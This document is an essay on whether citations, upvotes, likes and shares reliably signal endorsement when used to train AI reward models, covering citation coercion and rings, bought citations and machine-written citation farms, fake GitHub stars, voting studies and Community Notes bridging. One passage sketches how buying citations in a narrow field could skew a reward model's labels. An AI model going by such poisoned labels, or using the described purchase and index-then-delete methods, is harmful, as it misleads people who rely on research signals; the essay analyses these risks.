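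Barnett avoided both problems by analysing 37,332 published reviews. He looked at 441 cases in which the manuscript didn't cite the reviewer but the reviewer's first report mentioned their own work. When the authors then cited the reviewer, 92% of reviewers approved the revised version, compared with 76% when the authors didn't. Some requests were probably fair, because reviewers who suggested other people's papers were similarly reluctant to approve. Others were plainly unfair, as in 2024, when one group of authors cited 13 works that reviewers had "strongly requested" and added that the works were "completely irrelevant to the present work".

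Few authors are that frank, so readers usually can't tell a demanded citation from any other. In a survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, authors gave their lowest quality ratings to references they had discovered during peer review.

### Rings and purchases

Researchers can raise their citation counts by agreeing to cite one another, even if they have no power over anyone. Outsiders find it hard to tell such a ring from a small group of specialists who really use each other's work. In *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers*, Wren and Georgescu (2022) therefore looked for authors who receive unusually many citations from single papers by other people. In a sample of more than 20,000 authors, they estimated that up to about 16% may have manipulated reference lists to some degree. The method is meant to show which authors deserve a closer look.

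Paper mills, businesses that fabricate research papers and sell the authorship, form citation rings on a larger scale, often citing their own papers. According to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, they have produced more than 400,000 suspected papers in 20 years. *Fake publications in biomedical science* describes how some mills also bribe editors with a "citation booster", a promise to cite the editor's journal in other fabricated papers if the editor publishes theirs.

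Anyone can also buy citations directly. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invented a scientist at an invented university and ordered 50 citations from a company that advertised a "booster" service. They paid $300, according to Price's *Citation Black Market* (2024). The citations arrived in five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry, although the invented scientist worked on fake news. Two of the papers cited nothing from their reference lists in the main text. Richardson (2025) found a seller on WhatsApp offering 100 citations for $300.

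### Papers written to hold citations

Language models have made it easy to produce the papers that carry such citations. Before their purchase, Ibrahim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 20 articles under their invented scientist's name. The articles cited one another, and some also cited papers that didn't exist. Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations, ranking the scientist 36th among researchers who listed "Fake News" as an interest.

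In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026), Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues found the same method in commercial use. They collected 2,988 papers from five suspicious accounts on ResearchGate, a social network where academics share their work. About 1,000 seemed to exist only to raise other people's citation counts. Many were apparently machine-written, with untraceable co-authors. The team identified 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author had 436 citations on the site, and 51% came from these groups. Being cited in these lists doesn't prove that a researcher paid, because sellers probably also cite unconnected researchers to hide who their customers are.

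In another case, the data scientist Elle O'Brien found a reworded copy of her preprint under the names of six people who didn't exist. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reports that she and her colleagues traced 15 such copies on the preprint server SSRN, all citing the same conference paper. The researchers who gained the most citations denied involvement and said they had reported the fakes themselves. They could be telling the truth, since anyone can make a rival look dishonest by buying citations for them.

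Preprint servers and indexers handle fake papers differently. SSRN removed all 15 copies. arXiv asks new authors for a credible institutional address or an endorsement, and it was the only one of four sites where Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't register their invented scientist. Authorea deleted the fake articles after two weeks, but Google Scholar went on counting their citations. A seller can therefore upload a paper, wait for Google Scholar to index it, and then delete the evidence without losing the citations.

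### Bought stars and likes

Votes are even cheaper to buy. In 2019, researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought more than 25,000 likes and thousands of comments, views and followers on social media for €300. About four-fifths of this engagement was still online four weeks later.

The largest measurement of manipulated votes concerns GitHub, where programmers publish code and other users can give a project a star. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues searched the site's records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did little except give stars, and for groups that starred the same projects at about the same time. Most of the projects they flagged were short-lived fronts for malicious software. Fake stars helped projects attract real ones for less than two months, then made it harder.

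Stack Exchange votes are probably harder to buy, because voters have long had to earn reputation first and because the network automatically reverses suspicious runs of votes between the same accounts. Stack Overflow's new free votes weaken the reputation requirement.

### Why counting invites gaming

Academics gain a good deal from a higher citation count. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed staff at ten leading universities, and most of the 574 respondents said they consider citations when hiring or promoting. Of those, over 60% get the numbers mainly from Google Scholar.

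The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. The Bank of England had relied on a stable relationship between interest rates and the demand for money, but that relationship broke down. Goodhart proposed that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

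A year later the psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Under normal teaching, for example, test scores can be a good sign of what pupils have learned. Once schools teach for the test, the scores become a less reliable measure of learning and the teaching gets worse.

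A citation count is informative when authors cite only what they used, but once employers use it to decide whom to hire, a researcher can gain an extra citation either by paying $3 or by doing years of good research. Using counts this way also damages research itself, as Campbell predicted. Authors add irrelevant references to get past reviewers, and paper mills publish articles that nobody is meant to read.

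Training influential models on these counts would give people a new reason to inflate them. At present, academics and their employers benefit most from inflated counts. If a widely used model learned which research ideas to propose from citations, a company or campaign group could also profit from making its preferred line of research look successful. Buying fifty citations to one paper would hardly affect a model trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs, but in a narrow subject with only a few dozen papers, a modest purchase could change many of the labels.

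### Rare, except at the top

Defenders of these counts can reply, with good evidence, that outright fraud is rare and that developers can filter it out. Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and narrowed them to 114 whose citations looked highly irregular, though their criteria would have missed anyone who bought citations gradually.

They also devised a measure that separates suspicious scientists from successful ones. They take the largest number n for which n papers each cite the scientist at least n times, then multiply n by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those papers. No Nobel laureate scored above 2. Four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5, as did only a few hundred other authors in a database of 200 million papers. Using a more selective database also helps. Five suspicious authors had 96% fewer citations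 for their peak year in Scopus than in Google Scholar, compared with 43% fewer for similar authors.

However, manipulation that is rare overall can be common among the most cited papers. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers in a year, of which 100 earn about 200 citations each and the rest earn about 10. Fifty of the ordinary papers then gain 200 bought citations each, which would cost $30,000 at $3 per citation. Only 0.5% of the papers have bought citations, and about 1% of randomly drawn pairs contain one of them. But if a developer keeps only pairs with a gap of at least 100 citations, the winner of each pair must be one of the 100 successful papers or one of the 50 boosted ones. A third of the winners then have bought citations, and if these papers share a topic or a writing style, the reward model can learn to favour it. Requiring a large gap protects the labels against hostile citations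 and small accidents, but it makes this problem worse.

Real data show a similar concentration of suspected manipulation among high scorers. About one in six GitHub projects that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024 had taken part in a fake-star campaign, according to He and colleagues. That same year Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, excluded more than 2,000 candidates from its list of highly cited researchers over concerns that included excessive self-citation and suspicious group citing. The final list had about 6,600 names.

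Clarivate's exclusions also show that an indexer can catch many of these cases if it looks. Developers could do the same, preferably by deleting suspicious citations without penalising the cited paper, since its author may be innocent. But sellers can adapt, for instance by planting one citation in each of fifty papers instead of ten in each of five. And no filter can detect a single reference that an author added to please a reviewer. These references probably go mostly to editors, likely reviewers and prestigious journals, so they reinforce the advantage of established researchers.

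## What upvotes, likes and shares express

Most upvotes, likes and shares are sincere. They also seem simpler than citations, because nobody has to upvote a comment to refute it. Readers who object can downvote it or move on, so assumption 1, that the act is favourable, mostly holds for upvotes and likes, but less consistently for shares.

Assumption 2, that the person is responding to the view itself, is harder to meet. A comment can get votes for being funny, kind or well written. Some Reddit boards exist to collect screenshots of foolish or hateful remarks. Voters there upvote a post because they like the find, and the most upvoted posts often show opinions they despise.

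### Reddit's rule and what voters do

Under Reddiquette, Reddit's etiquette guide, users should upvote whatever contributes to the conversation and not downvote an acceptable post just because they dislike it. If everyone followed this guidance, votes would reflect a board's standards of discussion but not its users' opinions.

In practice, upvotes depend a good deal on agreement. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed active members of political boards on Reddit. For topics such as abortion and military spending, members chose which of two opposing views they agreed with, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to upvote someone else's comment expressing it. Across 439 answers from 58 people, this rating rose by about half a point for each standard deviation in how strongly they agreed. The survey didn't cover comments expressing views they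 rejected, so it can't show how often people follow the rule and upvote a good argument for the other side.

Members also seemed to hold back when they thought most of the board disagreed with them. They were likely to upvote 83.0% of the views they thought the majority held, and 65.4% of the others. If those rates held generally, a board split 60 to 40 on a question would look split 66 to 34 in its upvotes. But the difference may be smaller. After adjusting for strength of agreement, posting habits and several other factors, Zhao and colleagues estimated the difference at about a fifth of a point on the scale, which could be due to chance.

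Votes reveal opinions that people don't post in comments, because upvoting is anonymous and takes less courage. Members were likely to post only 27.9% of the views they thought unpopular, but they were likely to upvote about half of those they wouldn't post.

People can also vote on a post without reading it. In a University of Notre Dame study of 309 Reddit users, described by Gizmodo, the users had not clicked first on 73% of the posts they voted on. Some of those posts were probably pictures or jokes that users didn't need to open. But when someone votes on a link to a news article without clicking it, the vote reflects at most their opinion of the headline. Comments largely avoid this problem because their full text is usually on the screen. This is one reason to prefer votes on replies, which Wang and colleagues used for their preference pairs.

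### What earns a high score

If upvotes recorded only agreement, how a post is written would matter little. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) tested this in *The Language of Approval*, using posts from 100 Reddit boards in 2020. They compared posts in the top quarter of a board's monthly scores with posts from the bottom half on the same board and day, adjusting for the author's earlier scores, activity and account age, and for the hour of posting.

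The table shows their estimates for a post that is one standard deviation higher on each trait. The last column applies each estimate to a post that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a high score, which is the share of posts in their comparison that scored high.

| Trait of the post | Change in the odds of a high score | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion, instead of asking for specific help | +43% | 32% |
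| Easy to read | +40% | 32% |
| Large share of questions | −29% | 19% |
| Many conjunctions | −8% | 23% |
| Toxic language | −5% | 24% |
| Tentative words such as "maybe" | −3% | 24% |

A request for help with a broken laptop loses votes because it interests few people besides its author. Disagreement doesn't explain the loss, since the request contains hardly any view to disagree with. A large part of a post's score therefore seems to reflect how many readers want to join in. The penalty for tentative words is small, but it disadvantages writers who are honest about what they don't know.

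These observational estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else affects both the writing and the score, as an attached picture might. Goyal and colleagues treat the score as a sign of approval, not of accuracy or quality.

Users also rewarded different things depending on how they showed approval. At the time, Reddit users could pay to give a post an award or "gold". Posts that mentioned money had slightly better odds of getting each, and expressions of sadness raised the odds of gold by 6%, perhaps because people paid to show sympathy. Sadness hardly affected a post's ordinary score, and mentions of money didn't reliably predict it.

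Voters reward somewhat different things in comments than in posts. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) studied comments in threads retrieved for 10,000 questions about topics such as money, health, law and relationships. It compared the comments voters rewarded with those that Reddit Answers, the site's AI search feature, selected for its written answers. Voters and the search feature both favoured formal writing and disfavoured cheerful comments and accounts of personal experience.

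Voters gave slightly higher scores to toxic comments and to those expressing negative emotion, whereas the search feature was slightly less likely to pick toxic comments than equally prominent ones that weren't toxic. For posts, toxicity lowered voters' scores. One possible explanation is that a harsh comment in an advice thread often takes the side of the person asking, for instance by calling a cheating partner names. The effect on comment scores was tiny, but it means that developers can't assume votes on one part of a site reward the same tone as votes on another.

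Reddit Answers mostly selects comments that voters favored. The typical comment it selected had outscored 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the typical comment it passed over. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.5% of those selected. Its readers therefore rarely see an answer that voters rejected, whether the feature uses scores directly or selects for qualities that voters also like.

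### Votes and changed minds

The Reddit board ChangeMyView records something closer to endorsement. People post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Anyone who is persuaded, usually the person who posted, awards a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. A delta means that someone now accepts at least part of what the comment argues.

*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) finds that mostly the same kinds of argument earn deltas and upvotes. Inductive and probabilistic arguments, however, changed more minds than the baseline without earning significantly more upvotes. Personal stories and anecdotes did very well with voters whatever the subject, although voters in the advice threads scored accounts of personal experience lower. The two studies measure personal writing differently, but a board's purpose probably matters too, since a story can make someone doubt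 a general opinion, while a person asking about tax law may just want the rule.

This is good evidence that upvotes and persuasion are correlated, at least for whole categories of argument. It is weaker evidence about any particular comment, because the delta comes from one person who held the opposite view, while the upvotes come from onlookers, many of whom may have already agreed with the comment.

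### Two votes for one comment

The clearest natural test comes from LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and AI. After trying new voting systems in threads such as *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022), the site gave every new comment two separate votes in June 2022. The older vote, karma, is generally understood to express whether a reader wants more or less of such content. It moves the comment up or down the page and changes the author's standing. The newer vote shows whether the reader agrees with the comment and has neither effect. The Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good with limited resources, adopted the same system about two months later.

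On the Effective Altruism Forum, an upvote doesn't necessarily mean agreement, which users can mark with a second vote. Some users expected the second vote to add nothing because they thought an upvote already meant agreement. One wrote that they couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment and still wanting others to see it. Other users upvoted this comment as a useful contribution and marked that they disagreed with it.

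Such cases stand out because they are unusual. In the first months on the Effective Altruism Forum, comments with high karma generally had high agreement as well. There are at least three explanations, and they have different consequences for a developer:

- People may overrate the quality of comments they agree with. Karma then partly measures agreement, whatever the label on the button says.
- True comments may be both more useful and easier to agree with. The two votes then measure different things that happen to coincide.
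- Some comments simply have more readers, which raises both totals.

Differences in how many people read each comment could produce a strong correlation between upvotes and agreement votes, even if the two judgements were unrelated. Suppose a tenth of each comment's readers upvote it, and a tenth, chosen independently at random, vote that they agree with it. A comment with 1,000 readers would get about 100 of each vote, and one with 50 readers would get about 5 of each. Across many such comments, the two totals would be almost perfectly correlated, but knowing that a reader had upvoted a comment would not help predict whether that reader agreed with it.

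A better test would compare pairs of replies to the same comment, posted at about the same time, and measure how often the reply with more karma has less agreement. Developers would want to know this error rate because it shows how often a preference pair based on upvotes would favor the reply that readers agree with less. No one seems to have published it, although the public scores on both sites would allow a rough estimate.

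Even that estimate would need care, because established users' votes count for more on these sites, so a total isn't a count of people. Early on, a single vote could take a comment's agreement score to −10. Some agreement votes may also express loyalty to people more than belief in a claim. One reader of a list of the Effective Altruism Forum's most agreed-with comments of 2022 noticed that they were all defences against criticism or questioning, mostly of the movement's leaders.

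Users of sites with two votes can separate approval of a comment from agreement with it. When LessWrong introduced the change, one user explained that their single vote had combined how glad they were that someone had written a comment with how much they agreed with it. Others said they had trouble telling the two apart at all. Reddit has one pair of arrows, and its users discuss what a vote should mean far less than LessWrong's do, so most of them probably mix the two without noticing.

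### Sharing unread

Many people share things they haven't read, even though a share looks like a stronger commitment than an upvote because the sharer's followers see it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts that contained links, from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the time, people shared the link without clicking it. Politically extreme material and material that matched the user's own politics attracted more of these shares.

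The data were totals for groups of users, so they can't show whether a particular person had read the same article elsewhere. But for most of the shares, the person must have been endorsing only what a headline, a picture and a line or two of summary conveyed. Someone who shares an unread article because its headline favours their party may well be expressing sincere allegiance. The count then records support for a side, regardless of what the article argues.

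People also share headlines they would call false if asked. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines taken from social media, half true and half false. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would consider sharing it.

| Question | Gap between true and false headlines | Gap between headlines that suited and didn't suit the participant's politics |
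|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | 56 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Would you share it? | 6 percentage points | 19 percentage points |

Politics mattered about three times as much as truth when participants considered sharing news, although truth mattered far more than politics when they judged its accuracy. Most of them still said it was important to share only accurate news.

Pennycook and colleagues argue that people do care about sharing accurate news but aren't thinking about accuracy as they scroll. In one experiment, they asked some participants to rate each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether they would share it, which cut willingness to share false headlines by about half. They attribute roughly 51% of the willingness to share false headlines to inattention, 33% to mistaken belief and 16% to people who knew a headline was false and would share it anyway.

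These participants were answering a survey, not posting to their friends, and the split covers only false headlines. People who share a true headline are presumably more likely to believe it. Still, a share that someone would withdraw after a moment's thought is poor evidence of what they accept, as is a vote cast in a passing mood.

### Sharing to criticise

Unlike upvotes, shares can express open hostility. On X, formerly Twitter, a user can repost something unchanged or quote it with their own comment, which may well be an insult. In *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) examined four years of activity by a random sample of 1.5 million users. People shared posts from politicians, pundits and news organisations on their own side 13 times as often as posts from the other side. When they did share the other side's posts, they often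 added negative comments.

A ratio of 13 to 1 suggests that most political shares are friendly, but the hostile ones are probably concentrated on posts that outrage the other side. Suppose a moderate statement gets 300 shares, all from supporters, and an inflammatory one gets 200 from supporters and 250 from opponents who quote it in disgust. The inflammatory statement gets more shares in total, 450 to 300, although fewer people shared it in support.

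A developer can repair much of this damage when a platform counts quotes and plain reposts separately, as X does. Dropping all quotes would put the moderate statement ahead in this example. But it would also discard quotes that praise the post, and it would still count plain reposts by people who trust their followers to see how absurd the post is.

### Likes and what holds attention

There is less direct evidence about likes. People who like a post about a funeral aren't expressing pleasure at the funeral, and a friend may like a holiday photo mainly to show that they saw it. Public likes also affect the liker's image. X hid its users' likes from one another in June 2024, after Haofei Wang, one of its engineering directors, said that public likes discouraged people from liking "edgy" posts. People should be more candid when their likes are hidden, but hidden likes also include more posts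 that people enjoy but wouldn't defend.

Platforms usually predict many kinds of engagement, such as likes, shares and replies, and rank posts by a weighted total. In the formula that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People often reply to argue, so a post could rise because readers objected to it.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether ranking posts by predicted engagement gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they collected posts from the Twitter feeds of several hundred American users. Some came from the top of each user's ordinary feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the others were the newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets without knowing which was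 which.

Overall, people slightly preferred the posts that Twitter's ranking picked, but they did not prefer the political posts it picked. Of those political posts, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed, and 46% attacked a political out-group, compared with 38%. Readers said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents. So engagement was a fair guide to what people wanted for ordinary posts, but not for politics, the subject where posts most often express values.

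Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have left people with fewer posts from the other political side. Asking people directly removes the effect of impulse but not their wish to hear from people like themselves. The experiment tested a whole ranking system, so it can't show how much of the problem came from likes and how much from replies or shares.

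### A model of impulse

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how a platform could fail in this way even if it cared only about its users' welfare. They model a user who has two sets of preferences, acting on impulse when reacting to whatever is on the screen and on considered preferences when weighing the content's value against other uses of the time. Both sets affect how much the user consumes, which is all the platform sees.

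As a simplified example, suppose that, on reflection, a user values the first post in a session at 3 points and each later post at −1 point, because it wastes time. After every post, the user impulsively continues to the next with probability p. A session then has 1/(1 − p) posts on average, and its average value is 3 minus the average number of later posts. A higher p therefore makes sessions longer but less valuable to the user.

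| Chance of being pulled on (p) | Average number of posts seen | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 4 | 0 |
| 80% | 5 | −1 |

A platform that makes its posts more tempting sees consumption rise from 2 posts to 5 and concludes that its users are happier. But the value of a session has fallen from 2 points to −1, so a user who can still decide whether to open the app would do better to delete it. The platform would then lose, with no warning in its data, someone who had seemed to be among its most satisfied users.

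If impulse played no part (p = 0), people would continue only when the content was worth their time, and consumption would be a good guide to value. The model therefore doesn't imply that all behavioural data are misleading. The data mislead more when the act is more impulsive, and the same platform may record both impulsive and considered acts. Watching the next clip requires no decision, whereas an upvote on a long written answer may follow several minutes of reading.

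### Which acts carry the most endorsement

A separate agreement vote is the strongest evidence of agreement, because people are voting specifically on whether they agree and can vote no. An upvote on a comment is the next strongest, because the voter can usually see the whole text and can downvote if they disagree. The survey of political boards links upvoting to strength of agreement, and the ChangeMyView results link it to persuasion. But style affects scores so much that a higher score is much better evidence that readers welcomed a comment than that they believed it.

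Likes, plain shares and upvotes on unopened links rank below that. Most platforms have no negative counterpart to a like or a share, and the Facebook and Reddit figures suggest that people are often responding only to a headline. The order within this group is a matter of judgement. Pennycook and colleagues' results count against shares, while the 13-to-1 ratio shows that shares reveal which side people are on. To settle the order, researchers would have to ask the same people what they believed about items they had liked, shared or upvoted. Quotes rank lower still unless someone reads the added comment. Replies and viewing time come last, since a person can reply to a post or spend time viewing it while rejecting everything in it.

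Platforms record viewing time for everything anyone watches, and public archives hold enormous numbers of upvotes, but only a few small forums ask readers separately whether they agree.

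## Whose approval is counted, and what it shows

Even if every upvote were a considered statement of agreement, the total would describe only the people who voted. Assumption 5 is that adding up such acts yields values worth learning. This may be false if the voters differ from the rest of their community, or if the community is wrong.

### Who votes and who cites

Only published authors can cite, so those who publish most have the most say. A researcher who writes ten papers a year with 40 references each makes 400 citations a year, while one who writes a paper every other year makes 20. Patients, teachers and engineers who use the research without publishing make none. Counting citations may be a reasonable way to decide which laboratory methods work, but it leaves out most of the people with a stake in what medicine should aim at.

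Far more people can vote online, but few do so often. Some of the best figures come from Community Notes, a scheme on X in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. By the end of 2024, nearly a million people had written or rated a note (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*), out of X's hundreds of millions of users.

Some volunteers also rate far more than others. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.718 for ratings per person, on a scale from 0, where everyone casts the same number, to nearly 1, where one person casts almost all of them. A value of 0.718 is about what would result if 14% of raters cast 86% of the ratings.

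An active minority doesn't bias the count if its members have the same views as everyone else. But nobody can check this from the votes, because they don't include the views of people who didn't vote.

### Communities that reward opposite things

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise what a particular community values. It used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit boards in 2016 and 2017, half with scores in the top 5% for their board and half from the bottom 70%. The measure was how often a model ranked a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one, so guessing would give 0.5.

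GPT-4o scored highest among the prompted general-purpose models, reaching 0.62 when it was shown a description of the board and the comment being answered. Far smaller models, each trained on the votes of a single board, averaged 0.74. With a bare prompt, the general-purpose models rejected over 80% of the comments voters favoured. GPT-4o often dismissed short, witty or profane comments as low effort. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

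Some traits raised a comment's score on one kind of board and lowered it on another. Polite, supportive language was the strongest sign of a high score on advice boards, but a sign of a low score on gaming boards. Writing about oneself raised scores on advice boards and lowered them on science boards.

Even so, pooling the boards reduced accuracy only slightly. The best model trained on all 15 scored 0.73, compared with 0.74 for separate models, although each separate model had only about a fifteenth of the data. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *COMPO*, using about 1.4 million preference pairs from 187 Reddit boards. Telling a reward model which board a pair came from raised its accuracy by between 0.1 percentage points (for science boards) and 1.2 (for boards about gender and sexuality). Perhaps the wording of a question usually reveals which board it came from,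 or perhaps users of most boards want much the same from most answers. An average over all pairs also tells us little about the few on which communities really disagree.

People in one narrow specialism can disagree too. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven researchers in quantum algorithms chose between pairs of research proposals. Two of them judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five, the number expected by chance. Any single ranking must be wrong about one of them on each of those five pairs. After adapting to 15 earlier choices by each researcher, the team's system predicted both researchers' choices correctly on three of the five.

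Fan and colleagues picked this pair of researchers as an illustration. Across all seven researchers, adapting to the individual raised the score only from 0.680 to 0.693, or about one more correct prediction in 70. The adaptation started from a shared ranking produced by a panel of AI models that had seen how each piece of research was later received, including its citations. This common standard predicted the scientists' choices fairly well overall, but when two of them disagreed, it could not match both.

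### How pooling erases a smaller community

Suppose people on two advice boards often ask whether to turn down a job abroad to care for an ageing parent. Members of the larger board value independence and upvote advice to take the job, while members of the smaller one value family duty and upvote advice to stay. A developer collects 9,000 preference pairs from the first board and 1,000 from the second, and trains a reward model whose input doesn't include which board a pair came from.

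"Go" wins 90% of the pairs, so under the Bradley-Terry formula its score ends up about 2.2 points higher than the score for "stay". The reward model still reflects the smaller board's preference, since the gap would be wider if everyone had agreed. But the second model gets more reward whenever it answers "go", so training pushes it towards giving that answer every time. Members of the smaller board who ask it for advice then get answers that reflect the larger board's values.

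Even that trace disappears if both groups vote on the same replies, because the label is the same whether "go" wins by 900 votes to 100 or by 510 to 490. If "go" wins every pair, the reward model can't distinguish an almost evenly split community from a unanimous one.

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to include the board's name in the prompt. People preferred answers from models trained this way, and giving the wrong name made the answers worse. But the developer must know which community a user belongs to, and the method can't help a minority that has no board of its own.

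### Popular, right, and fit to act on

A representative, honest count would show that most people in a community endorse a view, but not that the view is right or that a model should act on it.

Popularity is good evidence of truth when people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, as the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed. If each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is wrong equally often. On a programming site, developers can check whether voters tend to be right by running the code in the answers they upvote. Moral questions have no such test, and majorities have a mixed record on them. In many societies most people once accepted slavery, and a model trained on their approval would have learned to defend it.

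A model also needs more than a correct view before it acts. Even if most people rightly believe that the rich should give more to charity, an AI system that manages a rich person's bank account shouldn't donate the money without asking. A majority can also have authority when it is wrong. If a town votes for a foolish speed limit, a self-driving car should obey it, because the residents knew what they were deciding and could all take part. But people who upvote a comment aren't deciding how a model should behave.

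### Hume's qualified judges

Defenders of citation counts can reply that they are relying on expert judgement, which is better than popularity. Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume to make this point. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), Hume accepted that beauty depends on how people respond to a work, but denied that all responses are equally good. For him, the standard is the joint verdict of critics with good sense, fine discernment, long practice, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice.

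Researchers meet some of Hume's conditions for a good critic. Most have read and compared hundreds of papers in their field, and they notice flaws that an outsider would miss. They are less clearly free from prejudice. When Huber and colleagues sent reviewers the same manuscript under different names, 65% rejected it under an unknown author's name and 23% under a Nobel laureate's. Hume's ideal critics also examine a work carefully before judging it, but many citations are perfunctory, and some come from people who haven't read the paper.

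Hume thought that good critics were rare, but a citation count includes citations from anyone who publishes. A developer could count only citations from the best judges, but would have to identify those judges by something other than their own citation counts to avoid circular reasoning. Hume also gave weight to lasting admiration, like that for Homer, which had survived two thousand years of changes in government and religion. A paper published two years ago can't have passed such a test.

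Even ideal critics would sometimes disagree without either being at fault. Hume allowed for differences of temperament and age: a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. The two quantum researchers may differ in this way. Hume's standard therefore gives more support to ranking an excellent paper above a poor one than to ranking two good ones. It is also a standard for questions of taste, such as whether a proof is elegant or a question is deep. To use it for moral values, a developer would need a separate argument that people who publish research are good judges of right and wrong.

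### Unpopular views

Training a model on approval also teaches it to avoid dissent, even if the developer doesn't want that. If a tenth of a community holds some view, GRPO will usually make answers that express it less likely, so the trained model may express it in hardly any of its answers rather than a tenth of them.

Favoring majority opinion would be a serious fault in a tool that people use to think. Many moral reforms and scientific discoveries began as minority opinions. Someone who rejects all experiments on animals, for example, should be able to get help working out what follows from that belief, without the model steering them back to what most people think.

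Developers could instead use the same votes to teach a model how many people share a view, then reward it for describing that support accurately and stating rival views fairly, whichever side is larger. Votes are better evidence of what people think than of what is right. The model still shouldn't repeat the majority's view in every answer, because a person who has already considered it doesn't want to hear it again each time.

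### Approval that crosses divides

Another repair is to give more weight to approval from people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. On Community Notes, a note appears under a post only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful, as X puts it. Raters mark each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X fits the following formula to the ratings:

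predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term reflects how generously a person rates in general. The viewpoints are numbers that the software infers from the ratings alone, without information about anyone's politics. It places people who rate notes alike close together. In *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the original system, the note term is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for viewpoints and generosity. X publishes a note if this term is at least 0.40 and the note passes further checks.

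Suppose the overall mean is 0.40, everyone is equally generous, and the raters form two camps with viewpoints of −1 and +1.

| | Helpful ratings from camp −1 | Helpful ratings from camp +1 | Helpful overall | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| Note B | 43 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 86% | 0 | 0.46 |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 1 in the first camp and 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.50 = 0 in the second, which matches the ratings. Note A would win an ordinary vote, but X would publish only note B.

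This example leaves out a penalty that X places on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for the rater and note terms as for the viewpoints, so the software attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can. According to Laprevotte, the penalty also acts like about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose real ratings would give it 0.50 without the penalty needs about 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Of the unpublished notes that fail only this test, about a third would pass if they got enough further ratings of the same kind.

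### What bridging has achieved

The published notes seem mostly accurate and useful. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and other research in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

The scheme's main weaknesses are speed and coverage. X publishes only about one note in ten, on average 26 hours after the post. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues estimate in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) that notes cut reposts by roughly 46% once they appear, but by only about 11% over a post's whole life. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reports in *The Trust Consensus Paradox* that only 10% of a sample of widely seen false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 received a visible note.

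X also publishes the smallest share of notes on subjects where people's values conflict. Andreou and Sirivianos found that it had published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. A model trained on published notes would have relatively few examples on these contested subjects. The evidence that published notes are accurate concerns factual claims. Agreement between opposing camps is weaker evidence that a moral view is right, because both camps may share a prejudice against a third group.

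Someone also has to decide which divides matter. The formula gives each person a single viewpoint number, which mostly separates left from right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second divide, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely split raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also barely split them on the second divide, but 11.7% of those that split them most on it. Some of the unpublished notes may be less helpful. X would publish fewer notes if it required agreement across both divides and more if it accepted agreement across either, and the ratings can't show which rule is better.

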